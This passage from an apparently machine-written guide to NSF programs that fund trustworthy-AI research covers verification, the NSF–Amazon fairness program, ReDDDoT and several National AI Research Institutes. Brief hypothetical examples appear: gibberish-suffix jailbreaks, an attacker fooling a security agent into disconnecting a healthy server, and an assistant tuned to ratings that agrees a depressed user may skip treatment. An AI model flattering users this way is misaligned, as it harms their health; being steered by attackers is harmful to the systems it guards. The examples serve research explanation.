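Applicants who claim an advance in this field should compare their tool with the best existing ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest contest, in which the organizers ran all the tools on the same type of hardware. To verify larger networks, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) borrows two techniques that companies use to spread the training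 of large models over many processors. This helps when a model doesn't fit into one processor's memory, but it does little about the doubling of cases.

According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), guarantees for large language models mostly apply to filters around the model, to the average over many prompts, or to the actions an agent takes, rather than to everything the model itself might compute. Erase-and-Check, for example, is a method for catching harmful requests that an attacker has disguised by adding up to 20 words of gibberish at the end. It removes the last word, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs a safety filter on every version. One version must be the original request, so the filter catches the attack whenever it would have caught that request alone. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter would miss without the gibberish.

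Even with a faster tool, researchers would still have to decide what to prove. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that people who could define correct behavior completely would probably not need a neural network. Provable properties are therefore usually partial, like the limit on the pump's score, which ensures that the pump doesn't stop without reason but not that it delivers the right dose.

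### Learned controllers with guarantees

Cyber-physical systems are machines, such as cars and insulin pumps, in which software controls something physical. NSF's program for them is now a branch of Future CoRe, with the same budget limits. The program's foundational track, described in NSF's *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)*, explicitly covers safe learning and verifying systems that contain AI. A second track is for projects that start from a particular community's needs, such as those of a town that floods. NSF may return a proposal that doesn't fit the program, and asks applicants to discuss their topic with a program officer well in advance.

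Breaking a system into parts can reduce the work a proof takes. NSF is funding a project to develop a method of this kind, which the researchers call compositional, for cars, robots and wearable medical devices. As with the bridge drone, a team working on a self-driving car could prove separately that the camera network's distance estimates are accurate enough and that the controller is safe whenever they are. If the camera and controller networks each have 20 neurons that could be on or off, the two proofs need at most about 2 million cases in total, while one proof about both networks together could need a trillion.

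Another project, in Irvine, California, combines proofs with monitoring. Its two test applications are automated insulin delivery and self-driving. According to the NSF abstract, the researchers first search automatically for network designs that balance accuracy, robustness and speed, since the network has to run on the device itself. They then prove key safety properties. For an insulin pump, one could be that it never gives insulin when the glucose reading is below a certain level. Such a proof assumes that the reading is right, so the researchers add a monitor that looks for abnormal behavior while the device runs. Finally, they test the whole system in simulation with noisy sensors, hardware faults and rare situations.

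This is a good model for a proposal because each part covers a weakness of another. A reviewer might still ask what the pump does when the monitor raises an alarm. Stopping insulin is safe for a while but dangerous for too long, so a complete safety plan needs more than switching the pump off when in doubt.

### Early-career awards

Early-career faculty can also apply for a CAREER award, which traditionally supports one person for about five years and requires a plan that combines research with teaching. It suits safety research that needs more time than a normal grant allows. But reviewers judge the applicant's promise as well as the project, and a junior professor may hesitate to commit five years to a subject that senior colleagues consider speculative.

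The CAREER projects on safety tend to address a neglected part of a problem that an existing field already recognizes. Ruchkin's *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* starts from the assumptions behind a guarantee. Engineers usually write these down from experience, which gets harder when the input is a camera image with a million pixels. For example, a proof might hold only when "the lane markings are visible", but without a precise definition of "visible", the car can't detect when that assumption fails, and engineers may have no way of knowing when to rely on the proof, even if it is correct.

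An earlier award, NSF's *Trustworthy Machine Learning from Untrusted Models*, ran from 2019 to 2023 and dealt with models that developers get from others. The researchers wanted a single theory covering both tampered models and tampered inputs, and a shared testbed for attacks and defenses. The subject has become more important since then because many products now start from a model that another organization trained.

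NSF also funds safety work through programs with no obvious connection to it. Lehigh University received $300,000 from a program that helps open-source projects become self-sustaining. NSF's *OpenTrustLLM* describes the project, which was to turn an existing platform for testing the trustworthiness of language models into one that a wider community maintains. The project might have struggled to get funded as basic research, since it mostly improves and maintains an existing tool. PIs with an unusual project should therefore search NSF's past awards by topic as well as by program, and contact the program officers who funded the closest matches.

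## Fairness and responsible-technology programs paid for with Amazon and foundations

In 2019, before Open Philanthropy paid for AI research through NSF, the agency started a program on fairness in AI with Amazon, which sold some of the kinds of AI systems the researchers would study. In 2024, NSF started a program on responsible technology with five foundations. Neither program dealt with alignment, but their terms are useful to anyone who wants to fund safety research through NSF or apply to such a partnership.

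### The program with Amazon

The first program's full name was the NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon. Henry Kautz, who ran the NSF division in charge, said that NSF and Amazon each intended to provide about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). NSF held three competitions and made 34 awards: 10 in 2020, 11 in 2021 and 13 in 2022.

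NSF planned to spend $7.6 million on six to nine projects of $750,000 to $1.25 million each in the first competition, and the same sum on 10 to 12 projects of $600,000 to $1 million each in the third. Projects could last up to three years.

Amazon's actual share is harder to work out. NSF announced up to $9.5 million for the 13 projects of 2022, but the amounts on Amazon's website add up to about $6.3 million. NSF's award listings include only NSF's part of each budget, according to its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. The amounts on Amazon's site probably also cover only NSF's part, because ten of the 13 are below the $600,000 minimum for a whole project. If so, Amazon paid up to $3.2 million that year, about a third of the total.

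Fairness is a research problem partly because its definitions can conflict. Suppose 50% of loan applicants in one group would repay and 20% in another. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly would approve those same percentages. To approve both groups at the same rate, it would have to reject some people who would repay or lend to some who wouldn't. NSF invited proofs of such conflicts, along with methods for detecting bias, explaining decisions and making systems usable by more people.

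Each proposal needed separate sections on transformative research, embedding innovations in real systems, and evaluation. The lead PI needed expertise in computer science, and the project had to "show computational innovation". A sociologist who wanted to study how a welfare office uses a scoring program would have needed a computer scientist to lead the team and something new for that person to build or prove.

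### What Amazon could see and what it got

Amazon took no part in selection. The terms NSF published in 2021 barred the company from reading proposals or observing the review. Open Philanthropy could later do both in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. NSF told Amazon only how many proposals came in, how many organizations sent them and how many fell into each rating category. Once NSF had chosen the winners, it gave Amazon their names, email addresses, institutions and budget requests so the company could pay them.

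NSF paid its share of each winning project as an ordinary grant, and Amazon paid its share through a separate contract or gift. The PI submitted one budget, then revised it after being selected and learning how the funders would split it. Amazon could require its own progress reports, calls and site visits, but NSF told researchers not to give the company anything confidential and did not share the reports it received from them. Amazon could not veto NSF's choices, but it managed its own agreements "at its own discretion", and NSF did not explain in the solicitation what would happen to a project if Amazon stopped paying.

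Amazon's scientists could advise a project only with the team's consent, and the team could ignore the advice. In 2019 NSF also allowed the company to provide teams with computing infrastructure and software, including prototypes. By 2021 Amazon could only refer teams to publicly available resources. NSF gave no reason for the change, which may have been a response to criticism.

The intellectual property terms were more generous to the company. Researchers had to release their code under a permissive license, such as BSD or Apache, which lets anyone build it into a closed commercial product. NSF and Amazon ruled out the GPL, which would require a company distributing such a product to release its source code too. They could agree on exceptions, such as for a team contributing to an existing GPL project.

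Researchers could patent their inventions, but had to give both NSF and Amazon a free, worldwide, non-exclusive license that either could extend to others. If a team patented a way to detect when a speech recognizer fails for people with a certain accent, Amazon could have used it in Alexa for free. A competitor might have had to negotiate a license with the university, though Amazon couldn't stop the university from granting one. Still, if Amazon paid only a third of the cost, it got free use of inventions that taxpayers had mostly paid for.

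### The dispute over Amazon's role

Researchers objected to the program within days of its announcement. Amazon was selling Rekognition, a face-analysis tool that, according to an MIT study, could not reliably tell the sex of people with darker skin in some conditions. Amazon disputed this and said that an updated version had performed equally well for all ethnic groups in its own tests, VentureBeat reported. Nicholas Weber, an assistant professor at the University of Washington, told the outlet that the program let Amazon "piggyback" on NSF's respected peer review and that the company should "just give money to the National Science Foundation."

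Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, pointed out that Amazon's leaders had published blog posts attacking two Black women's research on Rekognition shortly before announcing the grants. Gebru described the program as part of a "capture and neutralize" strategy, in which a company adopts its critics' language but carries on as before, in this case selling face analysis to the police. Gebru was involved in the dispute and had helped write a letter in which 78 scientists asked Amazon to end those sales. The timing gives reason to doubt Amazon's motives, but it is not evidence that the company influenced any research.

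Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, was more concerned about who sets the research questions. In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (Benkler, 2019), he accepted that companies' input was essential but argued that they must not keep their power "to frame research on how their systems impact society". He wanted publicly funded research, and wanted governments to insist that companies share data with independent researchers.

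*The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), written for The Intercept by a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, makes a related argument. It says that technology companies accept having no regulation, or rules that require technical adjustments, but oppose bans. Research on making a product fairer therefore supports the companies' position, even when the researchers are honest. The article's firsthand evidence is about a different organization, the industry-founded Partnership on AI. It mentions the NSF program only in a list of corporate initiatives, so its case against the program is by analogy.

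NSF replied to Benkler in an email to the trade publication that ran AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019). It said that Amazon would not choose the projects and that the results would be open to everyone. The agency also argued that partnerships bring real-world problems to university researchers and help their results reach the market. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* added that researchers could find more of AI's flaws if they had more data on how companies use it. But the terms did not oblige Amazon to share any data, so this benefit depended on the company's willingness to share it.

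In its statements on the later awards, Amazon praised the winners and did not address the criticism. These critics wrote before any grants were awarded, and no grantee seems to have answered them publicly since.

NSF's reply was convincing about how projects were selected, but Benkler had objected to how the program framed the research. In both the 2019 and 2021 solicitations, NSF wrote that funded projects "will enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". A researcher who suspected that police should not use face recognition at all could hardly have promised that. Barring Amazon from the review also did nothing about reviewers' own ties to industry. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), a study of such ties among computer science professors, concluded that they create a conflict of interest "regardless of intentions".

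### What the funded projects suggest

The awards suggest that Amazon did not steer the program away from its own business. NSF (2021) funded projects on bias in computer vision, including systems for law enforcement, and on organizing crowds to audit AI systems. Another project dealt with hiring, a sensitive subject for Amazon because it had scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down women's résumés. About five of the 13 projects from 2022 were also close to Amazon's business, covering speech recognition, face recognition, machine translation, predicting online purchases, and fairness in advertising auctions and pricing. The others ranged from crop maps to refugee resettlement.

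The 2022 abstracts fit the criticism about framing better. Nearly all the teams planned to make a system fairer, more accurate or easier to understand. None named an Amazon product as its target, and none planned to ask whether a system should be used at all. At Bowling Green State University, for example, researchers planned to explain risk scores to young people in the juvenile justice system and to check whether the scores work equally well for different groups. The Intercept writer had helped study similar scores for people awaiting trial and concluded that courts should not use them. The Bowling Green team might reach the same conclusion, but it started by assuming the scores would stay in use. Amazon probably had little to do with this, since it had no obvious stake in juvenile risk scores. Computer scientists tend to look for technical improvements whoever is paying, and NSF had asked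 for computational innovation.

A project led by Aaron Roth at the University of Pennsylvania aimed to make models fairer without making them less accurate. Researchers usually treat fairness as a constraint on a model, which tends to reduce its accuracy.

Suppose a lender's model misclassifies 10% of 900 majority applicants and 30% of 100 minority applicants, for a total of 90 + 30 = 120 mistakes. If the lender must have equal error rates but can't improve the model for the minority, it can comply only by raising the majority's error rate to 30%. The model would then make 300 mistakes, and nobody would be better off. The lender could instead find a second model that misclassifies only 15% of minority applicants and use it for that group alone. This would reduce the total to 90 + 15 = 105 mistakes without raising the majority's error rate.

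For groups that don't overlap, this always works, because the overall error rate is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share *p* of the applicants:

overall error = *p₁e₁* + *p₂e₂* + …

If one group's error falls and no other group's rises, the overall error has to fall. Overlapping groups are harder to handle because a change that helps women might hurt older people, some of whom are women, so the lender has to recheck every group after each change. The lender also has to find a better model for the minority, which may require more data, and discrimination law may bar it from using an applicant's group in the decision. Even with a better model, the minority's error rate in this example is still higher, at 15% against 10%.

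A company would welcome such a method because it makes a product fairer without making it less accurate, and the borrowers would welcome it too. The fact that Amazon could benefit from a project is therefore weak evidence that the public didn't. A better test would be whether the program's grantees later published findings that hurt Amazon as readily as other researchers did.

### Responsible technology, with five foundations

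NSF launched Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT) in January 2024. Its partners were Pivotal Ventures, the Siegel Family Endowment, the Ford Foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Most proposals had to concern AI, biotechnology, or preventing and limiting disasters.

NSF planned to spend $16 million on 28 to 36 awards of four types, according to its *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies* (2024).

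| Type of award | Maximum | Length | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | $75,000 | – | 8 to 10 |
| Planning grant, to prepare a larger proposal | $300,000 | Up to 2 years | 10 to 12 |
| Network, to start a community of researchers and practitioners | $500,000 | 3 to 4 years | 2 |
| Full project (minimum $750,000) | $1.5 million | 3 years | 8 to 12 |

NSF wanted teams from several disciplines and sectors. Companies, community organizations, tribal nations and some government offices could apply, while the Amazon program was open only to universities and nonprofits. Each proposal had to explain how the team would involve relevant people outside the research team, and reviewers considered this. NSF encouraged teams to work with the communities a technology affects most, but let them adapt this to the type of project.

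For example, a computer scientist in the Amazon program might have designed a fairer way for a city's AI system to rank applicants for public housing. In ReDDDoT, a tenants' association could have been a full partner and helped decide what should count as fair, or what an audit should check. NSF's suggested topics included ways to govern a technology as it changes and ways to define safety together with the people affected. ReDDDoT therefore suited research on AI governance, which rarely contains enough new computer science for CISE's programs.

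NSF gave more than $18 million to 44 teams in the first round. The average award, a little over $400,000, is far below the minimum for a full project, so many of the awards must have been for planning, networks or workshops.

NSF has archived the 2024 solicitation and issued a second, NSF 25-536, which HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies* lists with the same three subject areas. Proposals were due July 8, 2025, according to Grantexec's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies*, but it is unclear whether NSF made any awards from that round. NSF ended some existing fairness grants in 2025, so a researcher with a ReDDDoT idea should ask a program officer whether the agency still wants such work before writing a proposal.

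### What an outside funder has to decide

An outside funder has the most influence before NSF publishes the solicitation. Amazon never chose a project, but it paid for a competition on fairness in which computer scientists led every team. The foundations paid for a competition in which a community group could help set the questions. A funder with a narrow aim needs to get that aim into the required sections or the review criteria, since reviewers can easily overlook a phrase in the introduction. But if the scope is too narrow, few good teams may apply.

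Whether a funder should see proposals depends on what it could do with them. A company could learn about unpublished ideas that compete with its products, so keeping Amazon from seeing proposals protected applicants. A foundation has less to gain commercially, but applicants may still be wary of a funder that could later judge them for a different grant.

A veto over individual projects would undercut NSF's assurance that it chooses on merit, so a funder that needs a veto should make its own grants. A funder that partners with NSF can still keep some control by committing money for one round at a time, or by paying researchers separately, as Amazon did. Separate payment means more paperwork for each PI and puts the project at risk if the partner withdraws. Giving the money to NSF, as Weber suggested and Open Philanthropy later did, is simpler for researchers and makes it harder for the funder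 to pressure any one of them.

An AI company that wanted NSF to fund research on hidden aims in its models would face the same objections as Amazon. It could answer some of them by paying NSF directly, claiming no special license, and letting NSF invite studies of whether a model should be released at all. It could also promise in the solicitation to give every funded team access to its models, so that a team with unwelcome findings would not depend on the company's goodwill.

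## The National AI Research Institutes on trustworthy AI

NSF's largest awards for research on trustworthy AI go to National AI Research Institutes, centers that bring several universities together for about five years. An institute typically gets around $20 million, as much as NSF planned to spend on the whole Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. Congress gave NSF the lead role through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, according to *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, a document from NITRD, which coordinates federal computing research. The network had 29 institutes by July 2025, according to AIVO (2025), its coordinating hub. Many of them apply AI to a field such as farming or astronomy, and only a few work mainly on safety or trust.

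### How NSF chooses an institute

NSF sets the themes in advance and usually expects to fund one institute for each. In October 2021, it opened a competition offering $140 million for seven institutes on six themes, including "Trustworthy AI" (NSF, 2021). Each institute would get $16 million to $20 million over four to five years. Two excellent teams with plans for trustworthy AI would therefore probably have competed for a single award, and a team whose subject matched none of the themes could not apply.

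Universities and nonprofits could lead a proposal. An organization could lead at most two, and a senior researcher could join only one. NSF planned this calendar:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Teams send a preliminary proposal, with a six-page description and no budget |
| February 2022 | NSF encourages or discourages a full proposal |
| May 2022 | Teams send a full proposal, with a 25-page description |
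| November–December 2022 | Finalists meet the reviewers by video |
| April 2023 | NSF announces its decisions |
| June 2023 | Work begins |

NSF's advice in February was not binding, so a team that NSF discouraged could still submit a full proposal. NSF calls the video meeting a "reverse site visit" because the team comes to the reviewers instead of the reviewers visiting the campus.

As in the Expeditions program, a research plan could be out of date before the work began. The teams finished their full proposals six months before ChatGPT came out, and the finalists met the reviewers in the weeks around its release. An institute can change its projects but is still tied to its theme. NSF asked each team how it would end projects that no longer fit the institute's goals.

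In addition to NSF's usual two criteria, reviewers applied three others: what the institute would add to foundational AI, how well it would combine this with research inspired by a practical use, and what lasting effects it would have, for example through training. A plan to audit existing chatbots would probably have failed the first of these three unless it included a new auditing method.

Some of the money came from partners. Partner agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could observe the review. IBM, which helped pay for the cybersecurity theme, could not observe it, but NSF could show IBM the finalists' proposals and reviews and consider its comments before making the final choice. IBM therefore had more opportunity to influence the selection than Amazon had in the fairness program, where Amazon could not read any proposals. But IBM donated its money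 to NSF and had no control over how the institutes spent it. Its free license to their inventions covered only uses connected with its own products and services. Applicants could put trade secrets in a separate document that neither the reviewers nor the partners would see.

NSF funds institutes through cooperative agreements. It reviews each institute every year, sometimes with a visit and a panel of outside evaluators, and pays for the next year only if the review is satisfactory.

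### What a center can do and what coordination costs

A center is most useful when researchers in different fields depend on one another's results. To develop a trustworthy flood warning, for example, computer scientists must build a model, meteorologists must check its forecasts, and social scientists must find out whether people act on them. If each group applied for its own grant, the social scientists might get their money two years before there is a model to test, or not get it at all.

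Amy McGovern directs AI2ES, an institute on trustworthy AI for weather. In FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*, she said its seven universities had brought together people who "wouldn't normally work together", and that smaller awards to one or two researchers could not achieve this. A center can also train students at universities that seldom get large grants. About 50 students at Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi worked with AI2ES, including ten from a community college. These accounts come from the institute's leaders, who had just lost their funding. They also don't show how many students the same money would have trained through ordinary grants.

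Coordination takes up part of the budget. NSF required each institute to have a managing director in addition to the PI, an outside advisory board, a planning retreat in the first 90 days, and education and outreach programs. If seven universities share $4 million a year equally, and 20% goes to management, education and outreach, each has about $457,000 a year for research. That pays for five PhD students at the $89,750 per student-year in the earlier example budget, with almost nothing left for professors' summer salaries or computing.

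The $20 million could instead pay for 25 Foundation grants of $800,000. The institute is the better choice only if its parts depend on each other, and NSF warned applicants to the cybersecurity theme against plans that read like "many small proposals on disconnected problems". Studying how hospitals should supervise AI systems probably requires doctors, lawyers and computer scientists in several places, but studying whether a language model has hidden aims may depend more on having one good laboratory with plenty of computing power than on involving seven universities.

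### TRAILS

In May 2023, NSF announced the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) as the winner of the trustworthy AI theme. The University of Maryland leads the institute with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. NSF and NIST jointly fund the $20 million award.

The call for proposals was closer to AI alignment than its title suggests. NSF wrote that as researchers pursue general AI, the requirements for trusting a system "begin to resemble our requirements for trusting other humans", and that people want to know that a system will act in their best interests. But every proposal had to combine work on the foundations of trust, the building of trustworthy systems, and ethical and social questions, so alignment researchers would have been very unlikely to win without social scientists on the team.

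TRAILS planned to investigate what trust in AI looks like, whether people can rely on current technical solutions, and which policies can keep AI trustworthy. Its distinctive method is participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help design it. The institute combines this method with new technology and better-informed governance, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023).

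NIST's main interest was measurement. It wanted the institute to help develop benchmarks, test facilities and methods of certification. Trust is difficult to measure because people can trust a system too much as well as too little. Imagine a tool that advises a clerk on 100 applications for housing benefit, each of which the clerk must approve or reject. The tool is right about 80 of them. A clerk who always follows it will also get 80 right. A more skeptical clerk might catch 10 of the tool's 20 mistakes and wrongly overrule 5 pieces of good advice, which gives

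80 + 10 − 5 = 85 correct decisions.

If the designers added explanations so persuasive that the second clerk stopped questioning the tool, trust would rise but accuracy would fall to 80. This would look like an improvement in a survey of clerks' trust in the tool. A better study would record when clerks follow the tool and whether it was right each time.

NSF asked for systems that are both trustworthy and trusted. As in its program with Amazon, it also wanted the research to speed up the adoption of AI. Making a system trustworthy and getting people to trust it can be conflicting aims when the system does not deserve more trust than it already has.

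**Seed grants.** TRAILS passes some of its money on to small new projects. In August 2026, its fourth round gave five teams between $40,000 and $160,000 each, just over $515,000 in total (Ventsias, 2026). The year before, it gave just over $750,000 to seven teams (TRAILS, 2025). The average grant in both rounds was a little over $100,000, enough to fund about one student for a year. The grants are meant to produce early results that help teams win more money elsewhere.

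The 2026 projects illustrate the balance between safety and application. One team wants to make autonomous drones safer, which is close to the work NSF funded through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Another is studying how people express trust in AI, which could count as safety research if it helps detect when people rely on a system too much. Two others apply existing knowledge more directly, by helping local governments with AI policy and teaching students to evaluate AI.

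The fifth project, which TRAILS describes as a study of how to reestablish trust after AI failures, may or may not help make AI safer. A hospital whose diagnostic program has missed several cancers might regain doctors' trust by fixing the program and publishing new test results, or by apologizing and giving the program a friendlier interface. Only fixing the program would make patients safer, so the researchers would need to measure whether trust recovers faster when the program has improved.

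TRAILS also makes smaller awards for public engagement. In March 2026 it announced 11 awards of up to $25,000 each to help communities understand and influence AI, according to GW Engineering's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026). The awards fund outreach rather than safety research, although they may help researchers learn which failures matter to people.

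TRAILS has changed how it describes itself. In 2023 NSF stressed ethics, human rights and communities "whose voices have been marginalized". By July 2025 TRAILS also wanted to encourage "tech innovation and competitiveness", which better suits the current administration's priorities. The 2026 topics still fit the original plan, so the change in wording may have had little effect on the research. TRAILS was still active in August 2026. NSF planned for the institutes in this round to start in June 2023 and run four to five years, so the current award should end in 2027 or 2028.

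### Trustworthy AI for weather

AI2ES, led by the University of Oklahoma, began in 2020 with about $20 million over five years. The institute applies AI to forecasting hail, hurricanes and dangerous conditions at sea, which can save lives. In its safety research, the institute studies whether the forecasts are reliable and whether the people who use them understand how far to trust them. NSF described the aim as improving the "accuracy, reliability and clarity" of AI methods for weather.

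One project predicts when the water off Corpus Christi, Texas, will get so cold that sea turtles stop moving and float to the surface, where ships can hit them. Officials use the forecasts to close the bay, and rescuers collect the turtles. McGovern said in *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project* (Riddle, 2025) that better forecasts shorten the closures, which helps save hundreds of thousands of dollars.

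The forecast is useful only if its stated confidence is accurate. Suppose officials close the bay whenever the chance of such an event is above 60%, and the model gives a 70% chance on 20 days. If the model is well calibrated, the turtles will be in danger on about 14 of those days. If they are in danger on only 8, the real chance was 40%, and officials should have kept the bay open on all 20. The turtle forecast is useful only on that coast, but a method for detecting and correcting this kind of overconfidence could also help doctors or engineers.

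In June 2025, NSF told McGovern by email that it would not renew AI2ES, which had expected another $20 million over five years. The White House budget office told NPR that the institute had "wasted taxpayer funds to place climate change hysteria in AI models". Kevin Johnson, who had recently left his job as an NSF program officer, did not know the reason for NSF's decision but thought the agency might have expected a smaller budget. NSF did not explain the decision to FedScoop, but said that several early institutes were reaching the end of their planned awards and that more awards were possible.

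NSF renewed three other institutes the following month, so fear of budget cuts could explain why it renewed fewer institutes but not why it dropped AI2ES. The budget office's statement makes the institute's connection with climate a plausible reason, but it is weak evidence of who decided or what the reviewers thought, because the office made it after the decision, in reply to a reporter. NSF gave AI2ES an extra year to spend the rest of its first award. The institute was preparing to close in September 2026, according to Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026).

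### Agents for cybersecurity

The University of California, Santa Barbara, leads ACTION, short for the AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation. ACTION is developing AI agents that work with human experts to protect computer networks. NSF, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM fund the institute.

Most of this work applies AI to security. An agent that detects intruders protects the network whether or not the agent itself is safe. The safety research covers how much the agent may do on its own, how it handles uncertainty, and whether an attacker can mislead it. NSF listed all three among the possible topics for the theme.

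The three problems are connected. Consider an agent that is 90% sure that an intruder controls a hospital's server. Waiting ten minutes for a human decision would cost $100,000 if there is an intruder, and disconnecting a healthy server would cost $2 million. The expected losses are

waiting: 0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000

disconnecting: 0.1 × $2,000,000 = $200,000.

The agent should wait. But an attacker might imitate an intrusion so well that the agent becomes 99% sure. The expected loss is then $99,000 from waiting and only $20,000 from disconnecting, so the agent disconnects a healthy server, as the attacker intended. Letting an agent act alone when it is confident enough is therefore less safe the easier its confidence is to manipulate. The hospital could require human approval for the most expensive actions however sure the agent is, but this would slow its response to real attacks.

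NSF discouraged proposals that focused mainly on adversarial machine learning in general. A researcher who wants to protect AI models, rather than use them to protect networks, would therefore fit better in NSF's standing security program. ACTION was funded through the same competition as TRAILS, so its first award should also end in 2027 or 2028.

### Foundations of machine learning

The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML), led by the University of Texas at Austin, was one of the first institutes in 2020. NSF renewed it in July 2025 with $20 million for another five years. According to Austin Journal's *NSF renews $20M grant for UT Austin’s artificial intelligence institute*, IFML now wants to make models more accurate and reliable, and deep networks more robust and interpretable. It also plans to train large models more effectively and adapt AI to protein engineering and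 health care.

Robustness and interpretability are safety research, and work on reliability can be too. Protein engineering is an application. Work on better methods for training large models is mainly capabilities research, which may make AI more useful without making it safer. NSF credits IFML's work on diffusion models with contributing to popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. The exclusions in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems would have ruled out much of this work.

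Medical imaging shows how the same method can raise a safety question. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures, and researchers can use one to produce a clear MRI image from a quick scan. In a simplified form, the scan gives

*y* = *Ax*,

where *x* is the true image, *A* describes how the scanner works and *y* is the set of measurements. A quick scan takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so there are patterns *z* for which *Az* = 0. Adding such a pattern to the image changes nothing in the data, because *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax*.

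The model fills in the missing information with whatever was most common in its training images. If a small tumor closely resembles one of the patterns the scanner can't detect, a model trained mostly on images of healthy patients may leave it out and still produce a sharp, convincing picture. Safety research, as distinct from using AI to speed up the scan, would limit how often this happens or mark the parts of the picture that the model filled in. IFML's new plans include handling noisy data and improving reliability in health care, but nothing requires it to prioritize these over better image generation.

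### AI assistants

In July 2025 NSF also funded the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), led by Brown University. ARIA aims to develop assistants that are safer, more effective and better at adapting to each user. NSF named mental health among the areas the new awards would cover, and ARIA is the only one of the five institutes whose subject fits that area.

These aims can conflict. An assistant could learn from its users' ratings, and a depressed user might rate it highly for agreeing that it is fine to skip treatment. The better the assistant adapts, the more often it would agree. This is a form of the alignment problem, because what a user likes in the moment may differ from what is good for them. Safety researchers could study which advice an assistant should never give, however much a user wants it, and when it should refer someone to a human. An evaluation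 that measured only how long people kept using the assistant would not show whether it gave them useful support between appointments.

### Awards and renewals in 2025 and 2026

| Institute | Subject | Decision | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2ES | Trustworthy AI for weather | Not renewed, June 2025 | None beyond the first award |
| IFML | Foundations of machine learning | Renewed, July 2025 | $20 million over 5 years |
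| iSAT | AI partners for school students | Renewed, July 2025 | Share of $100 million |
| MMLI | Discovery of molecules | Renewed, July 2025 | Share of $100 million |
| AI-MI | New materials | New award, July 2025 | Share of $100 million |
| ARIA | AI assistants | New award, July 2025 | Share of $100 million |
| IAIFI | AI and physics | Renewed, June 2026 | $4.98 million a year for 5 years |
| AI4OPT | Optimization | Renewed, September 2026 | $20 million over 5 years |

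NSF, Capital One and Intel provided the $100 million, which includes $20 million for IFML (Davidson, 2025, *UT to Lead the Next Gen of AI*). The other four institutes and the coordinating hub therefore share $80 million. MIT News reported that IAIFI's funding increased from $4 million a year, and Granted reported that AI4OPT was renewed.

Granted's headline counts only two renewals because it leaves out the three from July 2025. At least five institutes have won a second award and at least one has not. This suggests renewal is much easier than winning an ordinary grant, but the numbers are small and the institutes had all won a demanding competition before. The table may also be missing some decisions, since NSF's first two rounds created 18 institutes.

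NSF has not opened a competition for new institutes since August 2023, and Granted found none open in September 2026. A safety team that wants institute money now has to work with an existing institute. TRAILS gave its 2025 and 2026 seed grants to teams from its four universities, so an outsider would probably need a collaborator at one of them.

NSF (2019) listed "Trustworthy AI" first among the themes when it opened the program, and it was still a theme in 2021. The closest theme in the NSF (2023) call was "Strengthening AI", according to Granted's listing. ARIA probably won under that theme, since the other new institute of 2025 is about materials. Once AI2ES closes, TRAILS will be the main institute with "trustworthy" in its name. The subject continues under other terms, such as "safer" assistants and "reliable" models. These terms are narrower, because a model can be reliable and still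 be unfair or give no reasons for its decisions.

### Judging the results

NSF's yearly reviews of the institutes can include outside evaluators, but NSF uses the reviews mainly to decide whether to continue funding. At the end of an award, the principal investigator writes a public summary, which NSF posts as written. An outside funder who wants to know whether the institutes are worth the money would need a more independent assessment.

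The results that NSF cited in 2025 mostly show how many people the institutes reached. For example, NSF reported that more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators had benefited from iSAT's tools and teaching materials. TRAILS could just as easily count its workshops or seed grants, but those counts would not show that any AI system had become more trustworthy. Better evidence would be that NIST adopted a TRAILS benchmark, or that a city changed or dropped an AI system because of its findings.

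Comparing winners with teams that narrowly missed out could help to assess Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but it would be harder to do for the institutes. Each theme has only one winner, so an evaluator would have to combine several rounds and would still have a small sample. Success would also be hard to compare across fields, because it is easier to tell whether a molecule works in the laboratory than whether the public trusts AI to the right degree.

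## Getting computing power and access to model internals

Researchers who study language models need graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run the models, and often need a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. A company's chatbot returns only text, so researchers need the weights, or special access from someone who has them, to see what happens inside a model before it answers or to retrain it and see what changes. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running a large one is expensive.

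An ordinary grant buys little computing power. The earlier example budget's $40,000 a year for computing buys 20,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour) at an assumed price of $2 each. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) includes a comment from a university researcher whose group could "barely" train "the smallest models".

NSF also provides computing time, mainly through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot. A team can apply without an NSF grant.

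### The first call and the first 35 projects

NSF launched the pilot on January 24, 2024, for two years, and expected to support 25 to 50 projects at the start, Axios (2024) reported. In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", with five aims:

- testing, evaluating and verifying AI systems;
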